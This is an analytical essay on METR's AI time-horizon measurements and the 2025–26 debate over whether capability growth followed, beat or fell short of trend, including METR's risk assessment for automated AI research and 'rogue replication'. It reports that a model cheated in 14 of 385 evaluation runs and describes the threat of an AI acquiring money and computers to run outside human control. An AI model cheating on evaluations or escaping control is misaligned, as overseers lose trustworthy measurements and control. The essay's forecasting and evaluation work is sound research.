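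METR (2026) tested this in a larger version of the review study. Four maintainers of three open-source projects judged 296 pieces of AI-written code from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The code came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also judged 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR scaled the models' results to that figure.

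After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic grading. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, which may help explain why some programmers were unimpressed by it. Unlike human developers, the models could not revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on their ability.

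The gap also seemed to be growing. Scores under human review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best on the benchmark when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. This is METR's most direct evidence that practical gains lagged behind benchmark gains, but it is too weak to establish that.

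### What METR found about productivity in 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February. Tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

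Neither result excludes zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Other developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The missing people and tasks were those expected to benefit most from AI, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured.

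METR regards the 19% slowdown as a result from early 2025 that no longer describes current tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest a "material acceleration". This goes further than the study, which describes its data as only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

METR's other estimates of the speedup vary widely. METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate the time saved in 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own staff. It got factors from 1.5 to 13, which it treats as soft upper limits. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer to one question was a factor of 2 for March 2026 and, looking back, 1.3 for March 2025. The first trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025, though for different people and a different quantity. METR's own employees, who knew about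 that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

Data from companies suggest that some of the gains from AI coding tools are lost in code review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted these tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but software output did not rise in proportion. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code came back for revision.

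## The view that the trend held

METR published its forecast on 19 March 2025, before any of the ten models in the table of May to November results came out. METR and others who relied on its data compared GPT-5 with this forecast and gave less weight to OpenAI's promises and users' first impressions. On this comparison, the new models did about as well as METR had expected, or somewhat better.

### A forecast made in advance

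In the first version of their March paper, Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a confidence interval of 171 to 249. They thought it unlikely that the true doubling time was much longer than eight months. The 207-day figure comes from the later revision.

A successful forecast is better evidence than a curve fitted to old data, because the forecaster can't adjust the curve to suit the results. METR's method also doesn't build the trend into the measurements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out that a model's release date plays no part in estimating its time horizon. The two Berkeley statisticians who wrote that critique dispute many of METR's individual estimates, but not the exponential growth.

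If time horizons had doubled every 249 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, they would have reached 88 minutes on the day OpenAI released GPT-5. Doubling every 171 days would have brought them to 109 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes, above both figures, though the true range is wider because the starting value is also uncertain. In its report on GPT-5, METR placed the result near the upper edge of its earlier forecasts and judged it consistent with the faster trend. Beth Barnes's "somewhat above-trend" comment, quoted in Transformer, dates from the same week.

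The same calculation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives 118 to 166 minutes, and METR's first estimate was 162. METR called this "on-trend". It also found that the result agreed with its staff's impressions of the model and with other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which all suggested a mild improvement over GPT-5.

The record models were one to three months ahead of the 7-month line, which CivAI took to mean that AI models were consistently overshooting METR's predictions. In January 2026, METR described growth over 2025 as "consistent with historical trends". Its original measurements, extended with new models to the end of November 2025, gave a long-run doubling time of 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223, only 16 days shorter than the March estimate.

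### Two meanings of "on trend"

These judgements refer to different lines. CivAI meant the 7-month line and treated it as a minimum that the best models kept beating. Barnes didn't name a line in the quoted remark, but she presumably meant the same one, because GPT-5 was well above the 7-month line and slightly below the 4-month line. METR's statement in January also fits the long-run trend. In its GPT-5 report, METR made the stronger claim that the result was consistent with the faster trend. It also called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "on-trend", which was a looser claim than either of these because the result was compatible with both lines.

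The first claim, that the 7-month line was a floor, did well. Each record model from Grok 4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was above the line.

The second claim, that the 4-month line was holding, is harder to judge because METR never settled on a precise rate for the faster trend. The doubling time for 2024 models was 104 days in the first version of the March paper and is 143 days in the revision. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's value, the first rate predicts 167 minutes for GPT-5 and the second predicts 124, and GPT-5 fell between them. For November, the two rates predict 334 and 205 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below both, at 173 minutes on METR's later estimate. The faster trend therefore described the record well in August but less well in November.

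For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the record time horizon was doubling every seven months or every four. Transformer took Barnes's comments to mean that models would be able to do tasks of several days within the next couple of years. A task of two working days, or 16 hours, is 2.8 doublings above GPT-5's horizon, which would take about 20 months at the slower rate and about 11 at the faster. Both rates fit that forecast, and Barnes's warning that the world was not on track to handle such models safely applies in either case.

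The difference is large for longer forecasts. In its March announcement, METR calculated that using only the 2024 and 2025 data brought forward the forecast arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks by about two and a half years. It also saw reasons to think recent progress was a better guide to the future than progress before 2024. Someone who heard in November that the trend was holding could therefore draw quite different conclusions, depending on which trend they had in mind.

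### How METR projected the trend to April 2026

METR used the trend in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report to judge whether OpenAI's next models might pose either of two main dangers. The first was that AI would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise cause a very rapid increase in AI abilities. The second was "rogue replication", where an AI system acquires money and computers and keeps itself running outside human control. Either danger could arise before a company released a model, so METR wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI might build over the next six months.

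METR resampled its time-horizon data many times, in the same way as for its confidence intervals. Each resample $i$ produced two numbers: a horizon $h_i$ for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a doubling time $D_i$, in days, for OpenAI's models over the past few years. METR then allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had a similar model in internal use before the release, and moved the starting point 60 days into the past. The projected horizon $t$ days after the release is

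$$H_i(t) = h_i \times 2^{(t+60)/D_i}$$

For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of these projections, a value that only one resample in 40 exceeds. For April 2026, that value was 13 hours and 25 minutes, about five times the model's measured horizon.

The formula shows what reaching that figure would require. METR gave only the month, so the following values are for 19 April, five months after the release. They use METR's first estimate of 162 minutes and the top of its confidence interval, 350 minutes.

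| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 162 minutes | 5.4 hours | 9.0 hours |
| 350 minutes | 11.6 hours | 19.4 hours |

From the central estimate, the horizon would have to double every three months to reach 13 hours and 25 minutes. If METR had badly underestimated the model and the true horizon was 350 minutes, doubling slightly faster than every six months would be enough. The 60-day allowance raises the projection by 22% on the 7-month line and by 41% on the 4-month line.

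METR called this projection aggressive and added a further margin. It thought most reasonable extrapolations of the trend would stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as the limit in its risk assessment. METR had chosen the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. OpenAI then shared confidential information that made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit, but outsiders can't check this part of the reasoning.

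The margin proved useful, because *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months after METR's report.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

METR argued that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would probably be unable to automate AI research. Such a model would fail more than half the time on tasks that take an expert longer than 20 hours, such as recreating a Flash video game by playing it, or writing a text adventure game to a specification. METR expected the model's 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, or five hours at most, so it would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for a new board game.

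METR had also tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two projects that METR thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, the text adventure and a program that recommends when and where to stargaze. Like GPT-5, the model failed all five attempts at each, counting attempts by an early version. It got noticeably further than GPT-5 on one attempt at the stargazing program.

A tenfold speedup is also a very demanding standard. If people must still spend a fraction $r$ of the original working time on checking and correcting the AI's work, the speedup can't exceed

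$$\text{maximum speedup} = \frac{1}{r}$$

At $r = 0.1$ the limit on the speedup is ten. METR thought that reviewing, understanding and correcting AI-written code would take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. Its earlier study of code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that a person would have needed about a third of the original developer's time to fix a submission that had already passed the tests, which would limit the speedup to about three. For a speedup above ten, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision.

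METR's last reason was that AI agents tend to do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. Agents that solved hard, hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic mistakes when they had to stock a vending machine. METR also mentioned the trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. That trial is now weaker support, because METR's February 2026 progress report describes newer tools as speeding developers up. But the limit on the speedup does not depend on the trial, and a developer who works somewhat faster is still far from working ten times faster.

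A risk assessment of this kind is most likely to go wrong if the measured horizon is too low, and METR looked for reasons it might be. METR found seven tasks that seemed broken or unclear, and removing them raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change. METR had also marked 14 of 385 runs as failures because the model had cheated. Counting successful cheating as success and also removing the seven tasks gave a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval reaching 17.4 hours.

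METR considered these changes too small to affect its conclusion. They matter more for the projection than for the model itself, because a higher starting point raises every later value in proportion. If the growth rate stays the same, removing the faulty tasks raises the worst case for April to about 17 hours, still below METR's 20-hour limit. Also counting the cheating runs raises it to about 26 hours, which is above the limit. METR had good reason to reject those runs, but the limit allowed for only a modest error in the starting value.

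The task suite also had few tasks hard enough to measure such a long horizon. METR estimated the top of its scale by imagining an agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. That agent would have a time horizon of about 10 hours on the full suite, and about 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. METR could have seen that a model was approaching the worst case, but it would have had trouble measuring how far a stronger model exceeded it.

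### How hard a test the 2025 models were

METR acknowledged that by November 2025 it had been making forecasts for only about eight months, and that the trend might prove less informative than it hoped. That was only enough time to complete one six-month forecast. The time horizon had doubled almost eleven times between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the new models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max added another 1.6 doublings.

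The 7-month line was also an easy test at first. o3 came out in April with a horizon of 94 minutes, which the line does not reach until about 2 August. If every company had stopped improving its models after o3, the record would still have been on or above the line for three and a half months. Even in November it would have been only 30% below, a small gap given how wide METR's intervals are. GPT-5's result was therefore more informative than the record staying close to the line, because it showed that the lead from o3 had not run out.

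The 4-month line is a harder test. It passes 94 minutes in late May, so a halt after o3 would have been visible much sooner. GPT-5 was almost exactly on this line, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was slightly below it.

The new models could also have refuted the forecast by doing much better than either line. METR most needed to rule out this kind of upward break in its risk assessment. A horizon of six hours in August would have been more than twice what even the 4-month line predicted, and no released model that METR tested came near it. The eight months of results were useful for checking this, though they covered only models that companies had chosen to release.

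A model can be on trend without showing that growth is exponential. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 re-analysis of METR's revised data, fits four kinds of growth: exponential, two kinds that speed up, and one that eventually levels off. All four fit about equally well, and adding METR's older models makes little difference, but the four curves give very different forecasts. On average, the exponential curve reaches a horizon of one month in September 2028, and one of the accelerating curves reaches it in November 2027. The curve that levels off almost never reaches it.

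*Position*, a conference paper against the exponential reading, fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds that the curve has already passed its steepest point. METR considers such curves a poor fit because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. Time horizons also continued to rise quickly in early 2026, which makes a turning point in or before 2025 harder to defend. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treats the on-trend results as evidence against the idea that progress began to level off soon after GPT-4. This is fair because the argument requires only continued growth, not a particular curve.

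A more direct test is to fit curves to models released up to a certain date and see how well the curves predict later models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with METR's revised horizons and three other measures, using data from 2023 onwards and comparing predictions mainly over six months. On METR's horizons and two of the other measures, a single exponential trend did worse than two separate ones, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for those that don't. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. Its result favours the faster trend over the view that the 7-month line continued.

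It is also unclear why the line should be straight. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rises steeply beyond 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The record-setting models of 2025 had time horizons in the steep part. To keep the same doubling time, they had to improve more than their predecessors in the flat part, so their results are more impressive than the chart suggests. But the paper gives no reason to expect improvement to continue at the pace needed for a straight line.

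METR warned that an exceptional new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power could suddenly break the trend, and it made its low-risk conclusion conditional on neither happening. It had similarly judged further "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 to be safe, defining this as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later recognised that this definition was circular, because a larger and more dangerous improvement would not count as incremental. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it used a period of six months instead, but it still had to assume no break in the trend. METR did not estimate how likely a break was, though it hoped to work with AI developers to do so in future.

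## The view that the expected acceleration had not come

METR's low-risk conclusion assumed that no breakthrough would suddenly speed up AI progress. Some forecasters had thought such a speed-up quite likely in 2025. A result on the trend line was therefore lower than they had expected, and they moved their forecasts to later dates. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued this view in the most detail. Others cited the same results as evidence against AI 2027, a scenario in which time horizons grow faster and faster.

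### Why some forecasters expected a jump in 2025

The main reason to expect acceleration was reinforcement learning (RL). Greenblatt set out the argument in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, May 2025). OpenAI had reported using ten times as much compute on RL for o3 as for o1, and Greenblatt guessed that this accounted for most of the improvement between the two models. He also guessed that o3's RL run had used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. If so, AI companies already had enough chips for an RL run about 30 times larger.

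He expected performance on software tasks to rise fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in RL compute, for at least two or three more such increases. From o1 to o3, the time horizon rose from 39 minutes to 94, or 1.27 doublings. If every tenfold increase in RL compute brought that much, a rough calculation suggests that a 30-fold increase would bring 1.9 doublings and a horizon of nearly six hours, without the companies having to wait for new data centres.

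To do RL on software, the companies needed more environments, which are tasks that a model can attempt and a program can score. Greenblatt understood that the supply of useful environments was the limiting factor in May, but the companies were adding to it quickly.

There were two other ways progress could jump. OpenAI might so far have used RL mostly on problems that a model answers in one go, such as competition programming, and barely started on longer software projects. And the disappointing results of very large pretraining runs might have had accidental causes that the companies could fix. In his May post, Greenblatt was doubtful about pretraining. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 had the largest known runs, and neither seemed much better than models trained with far less compute. But OpenAI had probably not applied RL to GPT-4.5 very effectively, because RL is awkward with such a large model.

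Greenblatt thought that a large RL scale-up and successful big training runs might have produced a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. In that scenario, models would also have solved most of SWE-bench Verified and 75% to 80% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. An eight-hour horizon would have been more than three times as long as the 4-month line predicted. To reach it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, the horizon would have had to double every 53 days.

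He took this possibility seriously, but it was not his central forecast. Shortly before GPT-5 came out, he predicted that its time horizon would be about 2 hours 45 minutes and said that more than six hours would count as a large jump. METR's first estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes.

### Greenblatt's August forecast

In a Redwood Research post on GPT-5, published on 20 August, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole history of the measure, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 2025 figure matches the growth from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August. Progress in 2025 had therefore been about 50% faster than the long-run average, which he called somewhat faster, but not much faster.

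He questioned whether the 135-day rate would last. The data were also consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released o3 in April, followed by growth at close to the old pace. From o3 to GPT-5, the doubling time was about 200 days. A comment on *METR Time Horizons* similarly described METR's 80% chart as showing stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid rise as companies scaled up RL, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. If RL had given a one-time boost, extending the 2025 average would count that boost again every year.

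For the next two years or so, Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days, between the 2025 rate and the long-run one. At that pace, the 50% horizon would grow from 137 minutes to two weeks (80 working hours) in 5.1 doublings, or 2.4 years, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028.

Greenblatt was more interested in when models would reach an 80% horizon of one month, because he thought AI might then begin to speed up AI research substantially. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 25 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 8.6 more doublings, or four years at 170 days per doubling. He wasn't very confident about extending the trend that far, partly because he expected growth in computing power to slow towards the end of that period.

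He calculated that the horizon would have to double every 96 days on average to reach the same point by the start of 2028, and he gave this a probability of about 25%. From that point, he thought it would probably take more than another year, with a median of around two years, before AI could fully automate research engineering, the programming side of AI research. Automating the rest of AI research might take another three to 18 months.

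Adding these central estimates together gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. Greenblatt's probabilities are roughly in line with this, though he also allowed for faster and slower routes:

| Full automation of AI research by | His estimate at the start of 2025 | His estimate in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | about 25% | about 15% |
| Start of 2033 | about 50% | about 45% |

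He wrote that most of the remaining scenarios with full automation before 2028 involved a fairly large breakthrough, not just steady progress with known methods.

### How an on-trend result can lengthen a forecast

It may seem odd that Greenblatt's forecast became longer after a year in which progress was faster than average. The reason is that his earlier forecast had combined two possibilities, a break above the trend and continued growth along it. If $b$ is the probability of a break, the chance of automation by some date is

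$$P = b \times P_{\text{break}} + (1-b) \times P_{\text{trend}}$$

Greenblatt didn't publish his estimates of these quantities, but an example with invented numbers shows how the update works. Suppose that at the start of 2025 someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a break, and that the chance of automation by 2029 is 60% with a break and 10% without one. Their overall chance of automation by 2029 is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%.

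The year's models then turn out to be close to the trend. Suppose this result is four times as likely if no break is coming as if one is. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a break falls from 30% to just under 10%. The chance of automation by 2029 falls to 15%, even though the forecast for a world without a break has not changed. Someone who had never expected a break would have had no reason to change their forecast.

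However, steady growth in 2025 also made it less likely that progress had been about to level off after GPT-4, and it gave Greenblatt more confidence in extending a fairly fast trend. He thought there was a reasonable case for raising the chance of full automation by 2033 as a result. In the formula, steady growth raises $P_{\text{trend}}$.

The size of this effect depends on the date. Suppose that the chance of automation by 2033 is 75% with a break and 40% without one. The lower chance of a break would by itself reduce the overall chance from about 50% to 43%. If the evidence against a plateau then raised the 40% to 42%, the overall chance would rise to 45%. For 2029, that evidence would raise the chance by much less, because even a trend that never slows would probably not lead to full automation so soon.

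Greenblatt judged that the opposing consideration was real but carried less weight, because he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was "pretty plausible" and it had not happened. He also had reasons to doubt that the trend would hold. Companies had not scaled up RL for long enough to show that it would keep producing gains, and pretraining seemed to bring smaller gains than before. The argument is sound, but how far the forecast should move depends on how likely such fast progress had seemed beforehand, which is largely a matter of judgement.

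### The AI 2027 curve and GPT-5's 80% horizon

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a "superhuman coder" arriving in March 2027. This AI can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. A chart in the scenario shows the 80% horizon rising from minutes in early 2025 to years by March 2027. The curve bends upwards on a logarithmic scale because each doubling is supposed to take 15% less time than the one before.

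The statistical model behind the scenario was similar but less aggressive. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes $D$ months and each later one takes $d$ times as long as the one before, then $n$ doublings take

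$$T_n = D\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

When $d$ is less than 1, this total never exceeds $D/(1-d)$, however many doublings there are. With $D$ = 4.5 and $d$ = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, even without counting any help from AI in AI research.

An AI with an infinite time horizon could do tasks that take people any length of time, at the required success rate. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that people manage long projects with general skills such as planning, organising and learning as they go, so an AI that had mastered these skills would need to learn little more to go from one-year tasks to much longer ones. METR (2026) agrees that growth should eventually become faster than exponential, but says there is little data on how much faster.

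In April, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had compared new models with the chart. Alexander wrote that OpenAI's latest models were on the faster curve. Kokotajlo wrote that they seemed consistent with it, but that it was far too early to call. Critics could make the same comparison once GPT-5 was released.

*tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential model. The chart showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and the horizon would have had to double every 45 days for the rest of the year to reach that. tdko also pointed out that AI 2027 had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best models scored about 75%.

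Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, agreed that progress seemed slower than in the scenario, and said that when it was published his own median forecast was later than its dates. He said the curve on the chart was a simplified version of the model, but accepted that it was reasonable to judge the authors by it. He also plotted simulations from the actual model, choosing those with faster-than-exponential growth that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. He thought GPT-5 did not strongly contradict these simulations.

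The authors later found that the chart was wrong. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the code had applied the 15% saving to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon instead of doublings of the horizon itself, which made growth in 2025 too steep. The published curve was at the edge of the range that the model produced, while the intended curve was well inside it.

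tdko's argument works against the four-hour chart but not against the model, whose simulations started on 1 April 2025. With the model's median settings and no help from AI in AI research, the formula above gives an 80% horizon of roughly 29 minutes when GPT-5 came out and 65 minutes at the end of the year. GPT-5's result is close to the first figure. As another commenter in the thread pointed out, its confidence interval was 8 to 65 minutes, so the result could not have ruled out a moderately higher curve either.

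A footnote in the AI Futures Project's reply shows that the estimated doubling time depends on the starting date. The growth from 15 minutes to GPT-5's 26 implies a doubling time of about seven months if measured from Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The footnote gives about four months if measured from the date the authors published their model. But it counts the time from 1 April to 7 August as 3.2 months, when it is 4.2. The corrected doubling time is 5.3 months, longer than the 4.5 months the authors had assumed.

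### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the dispute over later growth

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a harder test for the AI 2027 model. METR first estimated its 80% time horizon at about 30 minutes, while AI 2027's published chart showed four hours, eight times as long, only six weeks later. The AI 2027 model's median settings produce a milder curve, which gives about 51 minutes for when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. METR's estimate was about 40% below that, though 51 minutes was still within its confidence interval.

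The blog post *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* describes the new model as substantially above the trend line but well below the AI 2027 curve. (The model's 80% horizon is slightly below a 7-month doubling line that starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR's fitted trend is lower than that line.) The post quotes a response from Kokotajlo, who agreed that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his current forecast as "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.

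By early December, the AI Futures Project had raised its median estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. In the formula, with $d$ still at 0.9, this makes the date of an infinite horizon 10 to 15 months later. But the group said the new results were not the main reason for the change. Error fixes and other improvements to its original model, unrelated to GPT-5, had moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The group has since replaced the model.

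The group had also become more confident that growth would eventually be faster than exponential, and thought its original 45% had been too low. This is consistent with a disappointing 2025, because the group expects most of the extra speed to come later. Lifland's intuition is that a four-month project takes much more planning and correction of mistakes than a one-month project, while a four-hour project is not so different from a one-hour one. He therefore expects doublings to become substantially easier once horizons reach weeks or months. Models with 80% horizons of half an hour can't test this. Their results could show that the first doublings were slow, which matters for the date, but the case for a later speed-up depends on an argument about skills that little data has tested so far.

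Greenblatt accepts that growth will probably speed up in the long run, but he and Kokotajlo disagree about whether it will do so before the 80% horizon reaches one month. In August, Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that faster-than-exponential growth would make horizons double twice as fast, on average, as his 170-day trend. He thought Kokotajlo's figure was about 35%. If horizons doubled every 85 days, they would reach one month in August 2027, two years earlier than on the 170-day trend.

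Greenblatt had three reasons for his lower figure. A plain exponential still fitted the data well after many doublings. He also thought people's skills for long projects become fully general only at tasks of a few months, since someone who can do a week-long task may still lack the skills for one lasting several months. Finally, he expected AI to reach that point later than people do.

### Whether GPT-5 was a fair test

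A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that he was reading too much into one release. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, cut its prices, and avoid alarming the public while it kept developing something better. In the thread that tdko started, another commenter drew much the same inference as Wildeford from GPT-5's price and speed, and estimated that the model was about the size of GPT-4.1.

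There is good evidence that GPT-5 was not OpenAI's largest training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that pretraining would have taken 10<sup>27</sup> calculations if GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models.

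How GPT-5 bears on the forecast depends on why OpenAI chose a smaller model. If it did so to save money, GPT-5's time horizon understates what the company could have built. But Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and had seen this as a disaster. If so, one of the expected sources of a jump had already failed. Greenblatt leaned towards this reading, taking the choice of base model as some evidence that OpenAI considered RL a better use of compute than further pretraining.

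The objection is also weaker against the RL argument than against the pretraining argument. Epoch AI found that OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training, the stage that includes RL, on a smaller model. Greenblatt had hoped for large gains from that kind of work, but GPT-5's horizon was only about 50% longer than o3's.

Greenblatt replied to the commenter that his update did not come mostly from GPT-5. The release had only prompted him to write up what he had learned during the year. He conceded that a different title might have been more accurate. Before August, he had found Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 somewhat weaker than he would have expected if RL on software tasks offered easy gains. xAI also seemed to have scaled up its training a great deal without a large improvement, though he gave this less weight because xAI might have done it badly.

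A company's best model may be one it hasn't released. In July, an experimental OpenAI model that was not part of GPT-5 reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the usual gap between internal and public models is 1.2 months, with an 80% range from about a week to six months. If horizons double every 170 days, a model six months ahead of GPT-5 would have had a horizon of nearly five hours, well above the 4-month line. At that rate, OpenAI would have had an eight-hour model in August only if its internal models were about ten months ahead of GPT-5.

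## Whether the estimates could tell one line from the other

Supporters of all three views compared METR's central estimates with lines on a chart, but the 95% confidence intervals around those estimates are much wider than the gap between the lines. In the table, horizons are in minutes, and both lines again start at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 7-month line | 4-month line |
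|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 | 68–281 | 96 | 142 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as first published | 162 | 75–350 | 134 | 257 |

Both lines pass through both intervals, so neither result alone could rule out either line. If one treats the starting value as exact, GPT-5's interval fits any doubling time from 2.3 to 19 months, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's fits any from 3.3 to 21 months.

The intervals do rule out more extreme claims. GPT-4's interval ends at 10.3 minutes and GPT-5's starts at 68, so the horizon must have grown considerably between the two. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August, but 480 minutes is well above the top of GPT-5's interval on METR's original tasks. However, a single estimate is not precise enough to distinguish a seven-month doubling time from a four-month one.

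### What the intervals cover

Kwa and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling, which in effect simulates other versions of the task suite where some families of tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting estimates, so it shows how far the estimate might have moved if METR had written a different set of similar tasks.

Much of the width of the confidence intervals comes from the choice of tasks rather than from chance in individual runs. GPT-5 always passes some two-hour tasks and always fails others. Rerunning those tasks would not change its estimated horizon, but a suite with more of the ones it always fails would shorten it. METR (2026) later ranked the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

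The intervals also leave out any error in METR's figures for how long each task takes a person, in the shape of the fitted curve, or in METR's decisions about which runs were cheating.

The suite also has few tasks close in length to the horizons being measured. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that contains every record horizon from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Passing one or two more of these tasks can noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

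The post also shows how a few failures can shorten an estimated horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours but none of the six between two and four hours, and the fitted curve put its horizon at just under an hour. Most of those six tasks were cybersecurity contests. The post's author suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model on hacking for fear of misuse. If so, a weakness in one subject lowered the starting point of both lines and makes later models look further above the lines than they should.

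A commenter on the post pointed out that the models' raw scores are close together. Across METR's tasks, o3 scored about 66% and GPT-5 about 70%. Those four percentage points correspond to a horizon nearly 50% longer. In August 2025 the 4-month line was also about 50% above the 7-month line, so the difference between the lines equalled about seven tasks out of 170, if all tasks counted equally.

The post's more theoretical claim is that METR's choice of curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied by fitting a different curve, which also gave an exponential trend. The employee explained the trend by the fairly even spread of task lengths on a logarithmic scale and the fairly steady rise in models' raw scores. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length and found much the same trend, with somewhat wider intervals. So the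 trend doesn't depend on METR's curve, but the curve makes each estimate look more precise than tasks of similar length alone would justify.

### Why comparisons between models are more reliable

A comparison between two models is more reliable than their separate intervals suggest, because the models share much of the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose this shared error multiplies each true horizon $h$ by a factor $s$, and that models A and B also have errors of their own, $e_A$ and $e_B$. The ratio of their measured horizons is then

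$$\frac{h_A \times s \times e_A}{h_B \times s \times e_B} = \frac{h_A}{h_B} \times \frac{e_A}{e_B}$$

The shared factor cancels, leaving only the models' own errors.

There is good evidence that models tend to fail at the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the success rates of different models across tasks. Part of this arises because every model does worse on long tasks, but a correlation of 0.38 remained after they allowed for task length. Some tasks are therefore harder for many models than their length suggests.

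How much this helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the errors in the two horizons. If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two either way, and the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, then the ratio of the two horizons is uncertain by a factor of

$$2^{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}$$

This factor is 2.7 with no correlation, so a comparison of two models would be less precise than the estimate for either one alone. It falls to 2 with a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.36 with 0.9.

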